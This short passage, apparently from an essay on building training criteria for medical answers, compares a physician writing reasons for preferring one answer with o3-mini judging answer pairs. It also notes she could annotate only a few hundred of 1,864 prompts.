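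A physician who does these comparisons can also write down why she prefers one answer. o3-mini does the same with its pairs, but the physician knows ibuprofen is dangerous for this patient and isn't limited to the differences between the two answers. Her notes could become criteria for the next training run. She would write a few hundred at most for a collection of 1,864 prompts, so she would have to choose which prompts to look at.
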